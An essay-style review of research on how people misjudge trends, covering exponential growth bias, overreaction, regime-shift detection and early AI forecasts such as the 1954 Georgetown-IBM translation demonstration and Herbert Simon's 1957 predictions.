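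In another version of the experiment, the series ended with one extra month in which earnings returned to the £3,500 average. After this break in the trend, it made no difference how people had seen the series. An engineer who has closely followed her robot's progress may therefore lose her forecasting advantage after one bad month.

In Kusev and colleagues' model, someone who sees a series step by step forecasts a value close to the latest one, with no further growth. The model matched the average answers well, but the experiment was a weak test of it because the correct forecast was only £21 above the latest figure. The error from repeating the latest value would be small over one month but large over ten years.

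### Underestimating exponential growth

Forecasts fall furthest short when a quantity grows by a constant factor. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on this error, known as exponential growth bias. One series gave the figures for five successive years as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, each about 2.7 times the one before. Participants forecast the figure for five years after the last one. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but 90 per cent of participants answered less than half of that.

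Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarise the early results with a simple formula. When a series grows by a factor of $e^{b}$ each year, people forecast as if the factor were

$$\alpha\, e^{\beta b}$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 or slightly more and $\beta$ is usually below 0.2. In the example, $b$ is 1 and the true factor is 2.72. With an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.2, people would use a factor of 1.22 and forecast about 400 instead of 22,000. They multiply each year, as they should, but by far too small a number.

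In Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), people made much smaller errors with decreasing series than with increasing ones, and about a quarter of participants gave the correct answer when the decreasing series appeared as numbers. The laboratory could therefore report how many minutes the robot takes per shirt instead of how many shirts it folds per day. A fall from 64 minutes to 32 and then to 16 describes the same progress as a rise in daily output, but people may extend it more accurately.

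People seem to have trouble mainly with curves. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. The two studies only partly agree, because Harvey and Reimers found that people understated (damping) or overstated (anti-damping) even straight-line trends, depending on the slope.

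People can also underestimate growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), a study from the first weeks of the pandemic, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated growth over that period by 45.7 per cent. Someone who remembers recent progress as slower than it was will probably forecast too little, even if they correctly extend the trend they remember.

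### Whether 22,000 is the right answer

By January 2022, other researchers had cited Wagenaar and Sagaria's study at least 320 times, but critics have questioned it since the 1970s. One problem is that the study counts only the exponential continuation as correct, although other curves fit the same five numbers. For example, a fourth-degree polynomial passes through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 exactly but reaches only 4,353 in the tenth year. The study would count someone who gave that answer among the 90 per cent who fell badly short.

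In 1977, G. V. Jones proposed that people extend a series by fitting the simplest polynomial that passes through the numbers they see. If so, people who see more points on the same curve should give higher forecasts, because a polynomial through more points has more terms and climbs faster. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this with 128 psychology students, covering the same range with three, five or seven numbers. The series from 3 to 148, for example, might appear as 3, 20 and 148 or as 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. The table shows what their fitted equations give for this series, which would reach about 8,100 if it continued exponentially.

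| Numbers shown | Forecast from the simplest polynomial | Typical forecast by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | about 780 |
| 5 | 2,625 | about 440 |
| 7 | 4,035 | about 320 |

Forecasts fell as participants saw more numbers, the opposite of what Jones's proposal predicts. So most participants were not correctly fitting a more complicated curve, and with five or seven numbers their typical answers were too low by either standard. The objection still weakens the more dramatic descriptions of the bias, because some of the gap between people's answers and 22,000 comes from treating one of many possible continuations as the correct one.

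Later experiments avoid this problem by stating the growth rate. Everyone then knows that growth is exponential, and only one answer is correct.

### Percentages and doubling times

One such experiment took place online in March 2020 with 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020) was the first analysis of the results. Students imagined a country with 974 cases of a disease and estimated, without a calculator, how many it would have after 30 days. Half read the growth rate as a daily percentage, and the rest read it as the number of days cases took to double. They also estimated how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the spread from a faster rate to a slower one.

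| | Median answer, given a percentage | Median answer, given a doubling time | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 5,000 | 15,000 | about 13,000 |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 15,000 | 256,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the spread | 8,600 | 82,000 | about 985,000 |

At the faster rate, 90 per cent of the students who read a percentage underestimated the number of cases, compared with 67 per cent of those who read a doubling time. Much of this difference is probably because the doubling time makes the calculation easier. If cases double every three days, they double ten times in 30 days, and a patient person can double 974 ten times in her head. Growth of 26 per cent a day requires raising 1.26 to the thirtieth power, which almost nobody can do mentally. Someone who adds 26 per cent of the original 974 cases every day gets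 about 8,570, which is much closer to the median answer of 15,000 than to the correct one.

Most of the students answered too low, even though they knew about the bias. When they saw the question about fast growth again at the end, 83 per cent of those who had read percentages and 91 per cent of those who had read doubling times thought that most of the others had answered too low.

METR and others usually describe AI progress with doubling times, so their readers may underestimate it less than they would from a yearly percentage. A doubling time of seven months equals growth of about 228 per cent a year, and few people could turn that percentage into a five-year forecast without a calculator. A doubling time makes the calculation easier but gives no reason to believe that the doubling will continue, and a reader who multiplies correctly will still be wrong if it stops.

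### When something speeds a trend up

The students did worst when asked how many cases slower growth would avoid. They could have answered by subtracting their estimate for slow growth from their estimate for fast growth. Among those who saw this question first, 66 per cent of the students given percentages and 76 per cent of those given doubling times gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own two estimates.

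Ostinelli and Luna (2024), in *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations*, report a related bias. When an unexpected event alters a trend, people neglect how much it can speed the trend up more than how much it can slow it down. For example, an unexpected increase in carbon dioxide emissions would make global temperatures rise faster and an unexpected cut would make them rise more slowly, but people neglect the first possibility more than the second. They trace this bias to a naive understanding of physics, in which a trend has something like momentum.

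Suppose the robot's success rate has been rising slowly for three years when the engineer fits a much better gripper. Acceleration neglect predicts that people will raise their forecasts too little. If the laboratory loses half its funding instead, they should adjust their forecasts more adequately. This bias counts against the claim that a first success seems to promise a much larger jump whenever the success results from a discovery that will speed up later work. It applies less clearly when the success is the first progress anyone has seen, because people then have no earlier trend to adjust.

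### Forecasts of AI

*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) applied this research to AI. Its two experiments had several hundred participants in the United States, according to the University of Kansas's *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*. Participants tended to underestimate AI capabilities because of exponential growth bias, and they rejected the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves.

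Checking whether a person's predictions agree with each other is a good way to study how people extend a trend, because it avoids any dispute about how fast AI will really improve. Suppose someone predicts that a quantity will grow by 30 per cent a year for 20 years, which implies a 190-fold increase. If she then expects only a sevenfold increase, her two predictions contradict each other, probably because she added 30 per cent of the starting amount each year.

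The test is weaker if she means that the quantity is growing by 30 per cent now but will slow down later, or if the quantity is "AI capability" in general, which has no unit. The university's account gives no effect sizes, so it is evidence for the direction of the error but not its size. The account also contains a mistake that shows how hard these sums are. It puts the value of a penny doubled 64 times at more than 184 billion dollars, but the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

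Meikle thinks forecasts depend on motives as well as arithmetic. He argues that most people don't want AI to become more intelligent than humans, so they persuade themselves that it won't. For one of the questions, participants imagined AI systems equalling human intelligence in 20 years' time and said how positive they felt about it.

If wishes affect forecasts, their effect should depend on the capability. People may forecast too little progress toward a system that could take their jobs, and expect a robot that does their laundry too soon. Harvey and Reimers found a small effect of this kind in their third experiment. People's forecasts were about 2.5 pixels higher on average when the chart showed a company's profits than when it showed losses. Harvey and Reimers suggest optimism as a cause, though people may also have expected the company to act to reverse its losses.

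### One result instead of a series

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who had several data points on a known scale. Harvey and Reimers's participants saw 50 figures, Kusev and colleagues' saw 48 or 49, and Wagenaar and Sagaria's saw five. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process would continue unhindered. Someone who has just seen a first success has one result and no assurance that anything will follow it. Someone who also knows about last year's failures has two results, zero and one, but these give no growth rate to underestimate.

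In experiments on extending a curve, a participant who forecasts sales predicts more of the same quantity. A viewer who sees folding and expects the other laundry tasks to follow is making a different inference, often without a scale to measure progress, and these experiments don't test it. They also don't show that people underestimate change in every kind of series, since research on noisy figures without a steady trend often finds overreaction.

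Wagenaar and Timmers's experiment comes closest to the situation after a first success, because it varied how many numbers people saw before forecasting. Students who saw three numbers gave forecasts about three times as high as those who saw seven. They were no more sensitive to the rate of growth, but they were more willing to give large numbers, perhaps because a few big jumps had left them with a general feeling that the answer would be large. Even so, their forecasts were typically less than a tenth of the exponential value. The experiment didn't test anyone who had seen fewer than three numbers, so it doesn't show whether people would forecast too much from a single result.

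## When people expect too much change

People forecast too little growth mainly when a series has a steep, steady trend. When the figures go up and down without a trend, people often give too much weight to the latest one. Economists call this overreaction. Forecasters revise a forecast further than the new information warrants, then later have to reverse part of the revision. For example, the engineer overreacts if she doubles her forecast for the year after the robot has an unusually good week, then has to cut it when ordinary weeks follow.

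### Comparing errors with revisions

A researcher who wants to detect overreaction needs to know what a forecaster learned between one forecast and the next, and surveys rarely record this. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, got round the problem with a test adapted from the economists Coibion and Gorodnichenko. Whatever a forecaster learned should show up in how she changed her forecast, so the test compares each revision with the error that followed:

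$$\text{outcome} - \text{new forecast} = a + b\,(\text{new forecast} - \text{old forecast}) + \text{noise}$$

Suppose the engineer forecasts how many shirts the robot will fold in its next hundred tries. Each time, she starts with an estimate of 20 and revises it after watching a short trial run.

| Old forecast | New forecast | Revision | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | +10 | 25 | −5 |
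| 20 | 24 | +4 | 22 | −2 |
| 20 | 16 | −4 | 18 | +2 |
| 20 | 10 | −10 | 15 | +5 |

The slope $b$ is −0.5 because every revision was twice as large as it should have been, so half of it had to be reversed. A slope of zero would mean her revisions did not predict her errors, as we would expect from someone who uses information well. A positive slope would mean she should have revised further.

Bordalo and colleagues ran this test on professional forecasts of 22 economic and financial series. The slope was generally negative, and more so for series whose ups and downs fade quickly. But Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, ran the test on analysts' forecasts of company sales and found the opposite error, underreaction, for most companies.

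They also point out that the slope can mislead. If the engineer means to write 24 but writes 27, the slip adds three to her revision and subtracts three from her error, so random slips alone can make the slope negative. The test also works badly when good forecasters hardly revise, because it then has almost no revisions to compare with their errors. It also needs many forecasts, because one revision followed by one disappointment, which is all that a single first success can provide, may just be bad luck.

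### Series that fall back

In an experiment, the researcher controls the numbers and knows the correct forecast. Afrouzi and colleagues had a computer generate series by the rule

$$x_{t+1} = \rho\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $x_t$ is the latest value, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\rho$ is the persistence, the share of the latest value that carries over to the next. With a $\rho$ of 0.6, the best forecast after a value of 40 is 24. With a $\rho$ of 0, each value is independent of the last and the best forecast is always zero, the long-run average. With a $\rho$ of 1, the series is a random walk, which has no tendency to fall back, so the best forecast is 40.

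The baseline experiment had 207 participants, recruited online. Each saw 40 past values of one series and then, in each of 40 rounds, forecast the next two values and saw the actual next value. More accurate forecasts earned more money. Afrouzi and colleagues calculated the persistence implied by participants' forecasts of the next value.

| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Best forecast after a value of 40 | Forecast implied by participants' answers |
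|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 8 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 32 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 40 | 40 |

Participants overreacted most when the latest value had the least effect on later ones. In another experiment, with 204 engineering and computer science students at MIT, half were told what kind of rule generated the series. They made much the same errors as the others, so not knowing the rule doesn't seem to explain the overreaction.

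Afrouzi and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people are unsure of the long-run average and use the latest value as a guide to it, because going back over earlier values takes effort. In their results, people behaved roughly as if the series would settle halfway between its true average and the latest value. This also explains why people overreacted more in forecasts further ahead. With a persistence of 0.6, the best forecast ten rounds after a value of 40 is almost zero, since $0.6^{10}$ is about 0.006. But in their model, someone who has misjudged the average will still forecast about 18.

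Either of two small changes to the screen reduced the error. One group saw a red line at the true average, and another had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before making each forecast. Without these changes, when the latest value was 40, forecasts of the next value were about 9 too high on average across all the series. With either change, they were about 3 too high. Afrouzi and colleagues published the study in 2023 with the same main findings.

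This is good evidence of overreaction, but of a different kind from the one claimed for first successes. Participants expected a high value to last when it was about to fall back. They did not expect it to go much higher, and the implied persistence never exceeded 1. If the robot usually folds ten shirts a day, someone who sees it fold forty on its best day and expects forty tomorrow makes the error this experiment measured, which is different from seeing it fold one shirt and expecting ten.

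Technical ability also resembles the random walk more than the other series, because a laboratory that has learned to fold shirts rarely loses that ability. The overreaction disappeared in the random walk condition. But a measured success rate depends partly on luck, which does not carry over to the next test, so people may still overreact to a single good score.

### Exaggerating what the news has changed

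A theory called diagnostic expectations comes closer to explaining why a first success might make people expect something much larger. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed it in 2018, building on the representativeness shortcut. Their idea is that people overweight whichever outcomes new information has made more likely. For a numerical forecast, the formula is

$$F_t = E_t + \theta\,(E_t - E_{t-1})$$

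where $E_{t-1}$ is the rational forecast before the news, $E_t$ is the rational forecast after it, $F_t$ is the forecast the person makes, and $\theta$ measures how strongly they exaggerate. If $\theta$ is 0, the person is rational. If it is 1, they revise by twice as much as the news warrants. Estimates of $\theta$ include 0.34 from Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment, about 0.5 from surveys of economic forecasters, and about 1 from analysts' forecasts of credit spreads and long-term earnings growth.

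Earlier, the engineer raised the estimated chance of a laundry robot from 2 to 20 per cent when the robot folded its first shirt. With a $\theta$ of 0.5, the formula gives $0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.18$, or 29 per cent. But the formula is meant for quantities such as inflation. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the theory's general form takes the factor by which the news changed each outcome's probability, raises it to the power $\theta$, and multiplies the new probability by the result. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

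If $\theta$ is 1, the laundry robot's weight is $0.20 \times 10 = 2$, because it became ten times as likely. The chance that there will never be one fell from 98 to 80 per cent, so that outcome's weight is $0.80 \times 0.80/0.98$, or about 0.65. The engineer would therefore give the laundry robot a chance of $2/2.65$, or about 75 per cent.

| $\theta$ | Using the formula for quantities | Using the formula for events |
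|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 47% |
| 1 | 38% | 75% |

These figures only illustrate the theory, because the estimates of $\theta$ come from random numbers, economic statistics and company finances. But the theory makes two testable predictions. First, people should overshoot most after a surprising success. If the engineer had thought the first fold 80 per cent likely, the rational forecast would rise only from 2 to 2.5 per cent, and even with a $\theta$ of 1 she would go to about 3. Second, the overshoot should fade if a year passes without news, because $E_t$ and $E_{t-1}$ are then both 20 per cent, and so is her forecast.

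The experiment with random series counts against the theory in its original form. When values are independent, a new value doesn't change the rational forecast, so there is nothing to exaggerate and the theory predicts no error. Participants carried forward 45 per cent of the latest value. The theory also predicted less overreaction than participants showed in forecasts several rounds ahead. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) have since developed a version that produces overconfidence, and more overreaction when signals are weaker and when forecasts are longer-range. This version fits the claim better, because a single fold is a weak signal and a forecast about all the household laundry is long-range. But they built it to explain economic surveys and business cycles, and it has not been tested on technology.

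### Guessing whether a move will continue

People also look for patterns in the order of ups and downs. In *Predicting the next step of a random walk*, Bloomfield and Hales (2002) studied the idea from finance that investors use the number of past reversals to judge whether the latest move will reverse too. Participants saw the history of a random walk and predicted its next step. The history could not help them, because each step was equally likely to go up or down whatever had come before.

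Suppose one chart has gone up eight times in a row and another has alternated between up and down for eight steps. In both, the next step has a 50 per cent chance of being up. Bloomfield and Hales found that people were more likely to expect the latest move to continue after few reversals than after many, and that they took the number of reversals as a sign of what kind of series they were watching. In *Predicting the unpredictable*, Bao, Corgnet and colleagues replicated the finding that people chase trends less when a random walk has reversed more often.

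If this account is right, people who see a robot fold 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 shirts in five successive years will expect another rise, because the only change has been upwards. Other experiments with streaks favour a different account, in which people expect short streaks to reverse and long ones to continue. A single rise is the shortest possible streak, so on that account people should expect the robot to fail again next year. The two accounts therefore lead to opposite predictions about a first success, which is the case that matters here. Experiments with random walks are also hard to apply to technology. Experimenters know that expecting a run of rises to continue is an error in a random walk, but it may not be an error for a robot that has improved every year, since the robot may well go on improving.

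### Telling a real change from a chance result

After a first success, people have to decide whether something has really changed. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, give an example of each possible mistake. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving resources into X-ray-based manufacturing and moved significant resources of its own, expecting a fundamental shift in the industry that never came. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost the lead in the American market because it responded slowly.

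Their experiments turned this problem into a game with two bins of coloured balls. The red bin contains mostly red balls and the blue bin mostly blue ones. The computer starts by drawing from the red bin. Before each draw there is a fixed chance $q$ that it switches to the blue bin, where it stays. Participants see the colour of each ball but not which bin it came from, and estimate the chance that the switch has happened.

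The correct answer depends on $q$ and on how different the bins are. If a blue ball is $d$ times as likely to come from the blue bin as from the red one, then after a blue ball on the first draw

$$\frac{P(\text{switched})}{P(\text{not switched})} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times d$$

Suppose the computer draws a blue ball. If the environment is stable, with a $q$ of 2 per cent, and the signal is noisy, with a $d$ of 1.5, the chance that the computer has switched is 3 per cent. If the environment is unstable, with a $q$ of 20 per cent, and the signal is precise, with a $d$ of 9, the chance is 69 per cent. Someone who answers 30 per cent both times has overreacted in the stable environment and underreacted in the unstable one.

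Massey and Wu predicted errors of this kind because they thought people would focus mainly on the ball and too little on the process that produced it. They call this system neglect, an idea that extends Griffin and Tversky's distinction between how striking evidence is and how much it should count. Participants knew both $q$ and the contents of the bins throughout, so missing information can't explain the errors.

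In the first experiment, 40 people made estimates in twelve conditions, with four values of $q$ and three of $d$. Their answers varied too little between conditions. According to a model fitted to their answers, they treated a 2 per cent chance of a switch as if it were about 3.4 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance as if it were about 10 per cent.

However, people underreacted to blue balls in eleven of the twelve conditions. In the most stable and noisy condition, a typical blue ball justified raising the estimate by 5.6 percentage points, and people raised it by 2.2. In the least stable and most precise condition, it justified 23.1 points, and they raised it by 11.6. The shortfall in points was smaller in the stable condition, as Massey and Wu predicted, but it was slightly larger as a proportion of the justified increase. System neglect predicts where people will overreact more than in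 other conditions, which is compatible with underreaction in all of them.

The second experiment removes some of this ambiguity. Massey and Wu chose sequences of balls so that the correct final answer was about the same in every environment, at 40, 50 or 60 per cent. The 32 participants still tended to answer too high when the environment was stable and the signals noisy, and too low when it was unstable and the signals precise. Since the correct answers matched, random mistakes near the ends of the scale can't have produced the difference.

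In the third experiment, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball instead of giving a probability. They changed their predictions 42 per cent more often than an ideal forecaster, who would first predict blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy condition, people first predicted blue when the chance of a switch was 11 per cent on average, and in the least stable and most precise condition they waited until it was 90 per cent.

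The direction of the error therefore depended on how the question was asked. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give probabilities start from a low number and adjust it too slowly, while people who must choose a colour can't make a small adjustment. The same people could therefore be too cautious when a survey asks for the probability of laundry robots by 2029 and too excited when it asks for a yes or no.

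A later brain-imaging study, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, found the same pattern in 30 people. But a reviewer of the study pointed out that anyone who doesn't fully use the stated numbers will appear to neglect the system. Some participants may have ignored the numbers, while others may have combined them with their own expectations or avoided answers near 0 or 100 per cent. Which of these happened matters for explaining the pattern, but it matters less for predicting how the public will respond to a robot video, since most viewers are never given the numbers.

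### Which condition a first success resembles

Most first successes seem to occur in stable environments and to be noisy signals. In the earlier example, robots managed forty household tasks once in a laboratory but went on to do only two of them reliably, so lasting change was rare. One folded shirt is also a small sample, which makes it a noisy signal. If an unimproved robot would fold 2 per cent of shirts and an improved one 3 per cent, then $d$ is 1.5. An engineer who put the chance of an improvement at 2 per cent before the fold should raise it only to about 3 per cent afterwards.

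But if earlier robots had failed at 10,000 shirts, their success rate was probably below 0.03 per cent. If an improved robot would succeed 10 per cent of the time, $d$ is at least 333, and the same engineer should now think a real improvement at least 87 per cent likely. This first success is a precise signal, and system neglect predicts that people will underreact to it.

The two folds would look identical on video, so a viewer who reacts to what he sees will respond about equally to both, too strongly to one and too weakly to the other. The engineer knows how many attempts each fold took, so she and the viewer can err in opposite directions about the same fold.

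How often a field changes also matters. In a field where new methods regularly make old limits obsolete, and researchers test each system on thousands of problems, the environment is unstable and the signals are precise. People are then likely to recognise a real change too slowly, even if the same people overreact to a single demonstration in a field that rarely changes. A general claim that people overreact to first successes would have to average over both kinds of field.

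These experiments don't test whether people expect a larger jump, because the participants knew exactly what the blue bin contained, whereas nobody knows what the new regime is like after a first success.

### Conditions that favour each error

The table combines these results with those on trends and on judging evidence. Each row describes a tendency, usually found in one kind of experiment. Several of these tendencies can affect the same forecast in opposite directions.

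| | Favours over-extrapolation | Favours under-extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of evidence | One striking result from a few trials | A modest gain measured over many trials |
| Precision of the signal | The result could easily be luck | The result would be very unlikely without a real change |
| How often real changes occur | Rarely | Often |
| What happens to high values | They soon fall back | They last, or grow by a constant factor |
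| Shape of the trend so far | Nearly flat or levelling off | Steep or accelerating |
| Past reversals | Few | Many |
| Starting point of the estimate | A high number, such as a publicised target | The present level, or zero |
| Form of the question | A choice between two outcomes | A probability |

Forecasting further ahead can make either error worse, so the table doesn't include the distance of the forecast. At longer distances, people overreact more if the series keeps returning to its average and underestimate growth by more if it is exponential. To know which error to expect in a ten-year forecast of robots, we would need to know which kind of series their progress will follow, and that is usually what people disagree about.

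### From random series to technology

The results about how people weigh evidence probably apply best to machines. People have to decide how much a few observations prove whether they are watching coloured balls or robots, and there is no obvious reason why they should be better at this with robots. The results about series that fall back apply less well, except to noisy measurements such as a score from one small test.

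Asset prices are less direct evidence of what people expect. Afrouzi and colleagues examined American stock returns from 1980 to 2019 and confirmed that shares priced low relative to the company's book value later earned more on average. A common explanation is that investors had overreacted to bad news and pushed the price too low. In line with their experiment, the effect was stronger among companies whose sales growth was less persistent. But higher returns can also be a reward for taking risks, and investors may pay a high price because they expect others to pay more. A boom in the shares of robot makers would therefore be weak evidence that people expected too much of robots.

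In *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020) found that after a shock to the whole economy, forecasts move too little at first and too far later on. They think the best explanation is that information reaches people unevenly and that people over-extrapolate from it. If expectations about technology work the same way, the public would underrate a first success in its first weeks and overrate it later, once everyone had heard of it. Lovelace described the reverse order, and researchers couldn't distinguish the two patterns with a single survey.

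Researchers could apply the error-on-revision test directly to technology. For each of many first successes, they would need forecasts of the same larger advance from before and after the success, and would then have to wait to see whether the advance arrived. Suppose forecasters raised their probability of the larger advance from 2 to 30 per cent after each of a hundred first successes, and twenty of them led to it. The later forecasts would be ten points too high on average, so the forecasters should have revised by 18 points instead of 28. If forty led to it, the same revisions would have been ten points too small.

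## Early AI demonstrations and the predictions that followed

Nobody seems to have collected forecasts from before and after many first successes. But in a few well-documented cases from the early decades of AI, researchers showed a machine doing something new and said publicly what they expected next.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into a computer, and it printed them in English. Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had organised the demonstration with IBM. The next day, the *New York Times* reported on its front page what was believed to be the first successful machine translation of meaningful text.

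Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains that the program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. Each item carried codes that determined which rule applied. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle", so one rule checked the ending and chose "angle" before *-a* and "coal" before *-ya*. Another rule reversed two neighbouring words to turn the Russian "general major" into "major general".

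The program's rules could look only at neighbouring items and choose between at most two translations. The sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. Most of the sixty or so were about organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical method from potatoes". With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated more sentences with the same structure. Journalists preferred to quote the sentences on general subjects, but the team had written special dictionary entries and codes for those. Hutchins concludes that nobody could have extended this program to cover the language in general. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers gave up the 1954 method within a few months.

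Dostert's forecast was more careful than its reputation suggests. According to Hutchins's longer account, *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Dostert stressed that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he thought that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages.

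The newspapers printed such forecasts and also reported that the program had only 250 words and six rules, so readers could see how small the first step was and still expect a far larger one. This is the inference that the claim describes. Readers couldn't see that the team had fitted the program to the demonstration sentences.

One newspaper also reported a prediction that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used one rule for about every 42 dictionary items. At that rate, 20,000 words would need about 480 rules, so the prediction assumed that each rule would cover nearly five times as many words. A bigger dictionary makes this less likely, because it has more words with several meanings and more ways to combine words.

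Dostert's own beliefs are harder to establish. Hutchins thinks one of Dostert's main aims was to attract research funds. A forecast made for that purpose may be more optimistic than what its author privately expects, and the historical record usually contains only the public forecast.

### The verdict of 1966

After a decade of disappointing results, the American agencies that funded the research set up a committee to review it. The committee, ALPAC (1966), reported that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that there was no immediate prospect of one doing so. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more to produce than ordinary ones. One system translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics".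 In a test with physics papers, readers of uncorrected machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

ALPAC called the early results in machine translation "deceptively encouraging". It printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside recent output and pointed out that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins objects that this comparison was invalid because the 1954 program was a showcase for a few chosen sentences. His objection also applies to forecasts based on the demonstration. Researchers had moved on to a much harder task by the 1960s, so comparing their output with the 1954 sentences would wrongly suggest that machines were getting worse at translation.

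The committee thought a quick solution to machine translation very unlikely, though it did not call the task impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible one day but said it was anybody's guess when. Language Log's *These can be aptly compared with the challenges* notes that people widely credit the report with ending nearly all American government support for the field for more than two decades. If so, the committee's pessimism helped cause the slow progress it had forecast.

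Free machine translation reached the web in the late 1990s, about four decades later than Dostert had predicted. Its quality improved sharply after Google changed to neural networks in 2016.

### Simon's four predictions

In November 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He also made four predictions for the next ten years, which Dreyfus (1965) quotes in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.

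| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem since the 1930s, though a person had proposed it |
| A computer will write music that critics consider to have real aesthetic value | No agreed date |
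| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | It has not happened |

Simon had some first successes to support his predictions. In 1956, a program at the Los Alamos laboratory played legal but poor chess on a reduced six-by-six board and beat a beginner. In 1958, he and his colleagues wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed to fulfil the predictions about mathematics and music. Two years later, a ten-year-old novice beat their own chess program in 35 moves. The best chess programs were still well below master level in 1968, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks predictions about AI.

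Simon never conceded that he was wrong. In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an exchange of emails, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. His assessment is defensible if the question was whether computers could ever do such things, but he had set a deadline of ten years, and chess took forty.

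Other researchers set even shorter deadlines. In 1960, Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. By 1965, Dreyfus could count this prediction as a failure. He also found that the program's first success had been overrated. A leading scientist had praised it for a proof about triangles that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Pappus had published the proof in about 300 AD.

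### The first step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who named the first step fallacy, organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, he recalls that researchers solved many problems quickly and came to feel that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) reports his more general claim that getting a machine to do a task badly is usually a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing the task correctly.

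Suppose a translation system has to overcome 100 problems, of which ninety take a week each and ten take two years each. Researchers who start with the easy ones will have solved 90 per cent of the problems after ninety weeks. If they extend the trend, they will expect to finish in another ten weeks. But they will have twenty years of work left, because they will have done only 8 per cent of the work.

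The remaining problems may also be of a different kind that more of the same work would never solve. Bar-Hillel (1959), in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, argued that translation faced such a problem. His best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for his toy box. To realise that the pen is a playpen, a translator has to know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. No rule about neighbouring words or word endings can supply that knowledge.

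Dreyfus extended the argument to AI as a whole. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he found the same sequence of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. He concluded that digital computers could manage only some kinds of intelligent activity, and that significant progress on the rest would need an entirely different sort of machine. Much later he compared the researchers to someone who climbs a hill and concludes that he will reach the sky if he keeps going.

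Bar-Hillel's argument is stronger because it requires only that people solve easy problems first, which they nearly always do. Dreyfus's comparison assumes that the goal is out of reach, which his opponents denied. Under either argument, a first success is still evidence. In the earlier example, the first fold rightly raised the chance of a laundry robot from 2 per cent to 20, though that is still far from certain.

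### Papert's reply and two games of chess

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He denied that the field had stagnated and complained that Dreyfus never said how he measured progress. Papert argued that people in a young field build complete machines that anyone can judge. Later, he argued, they work on specialised technical problems, and an outsider who looks only at finished machines mistakes this for a standstill.

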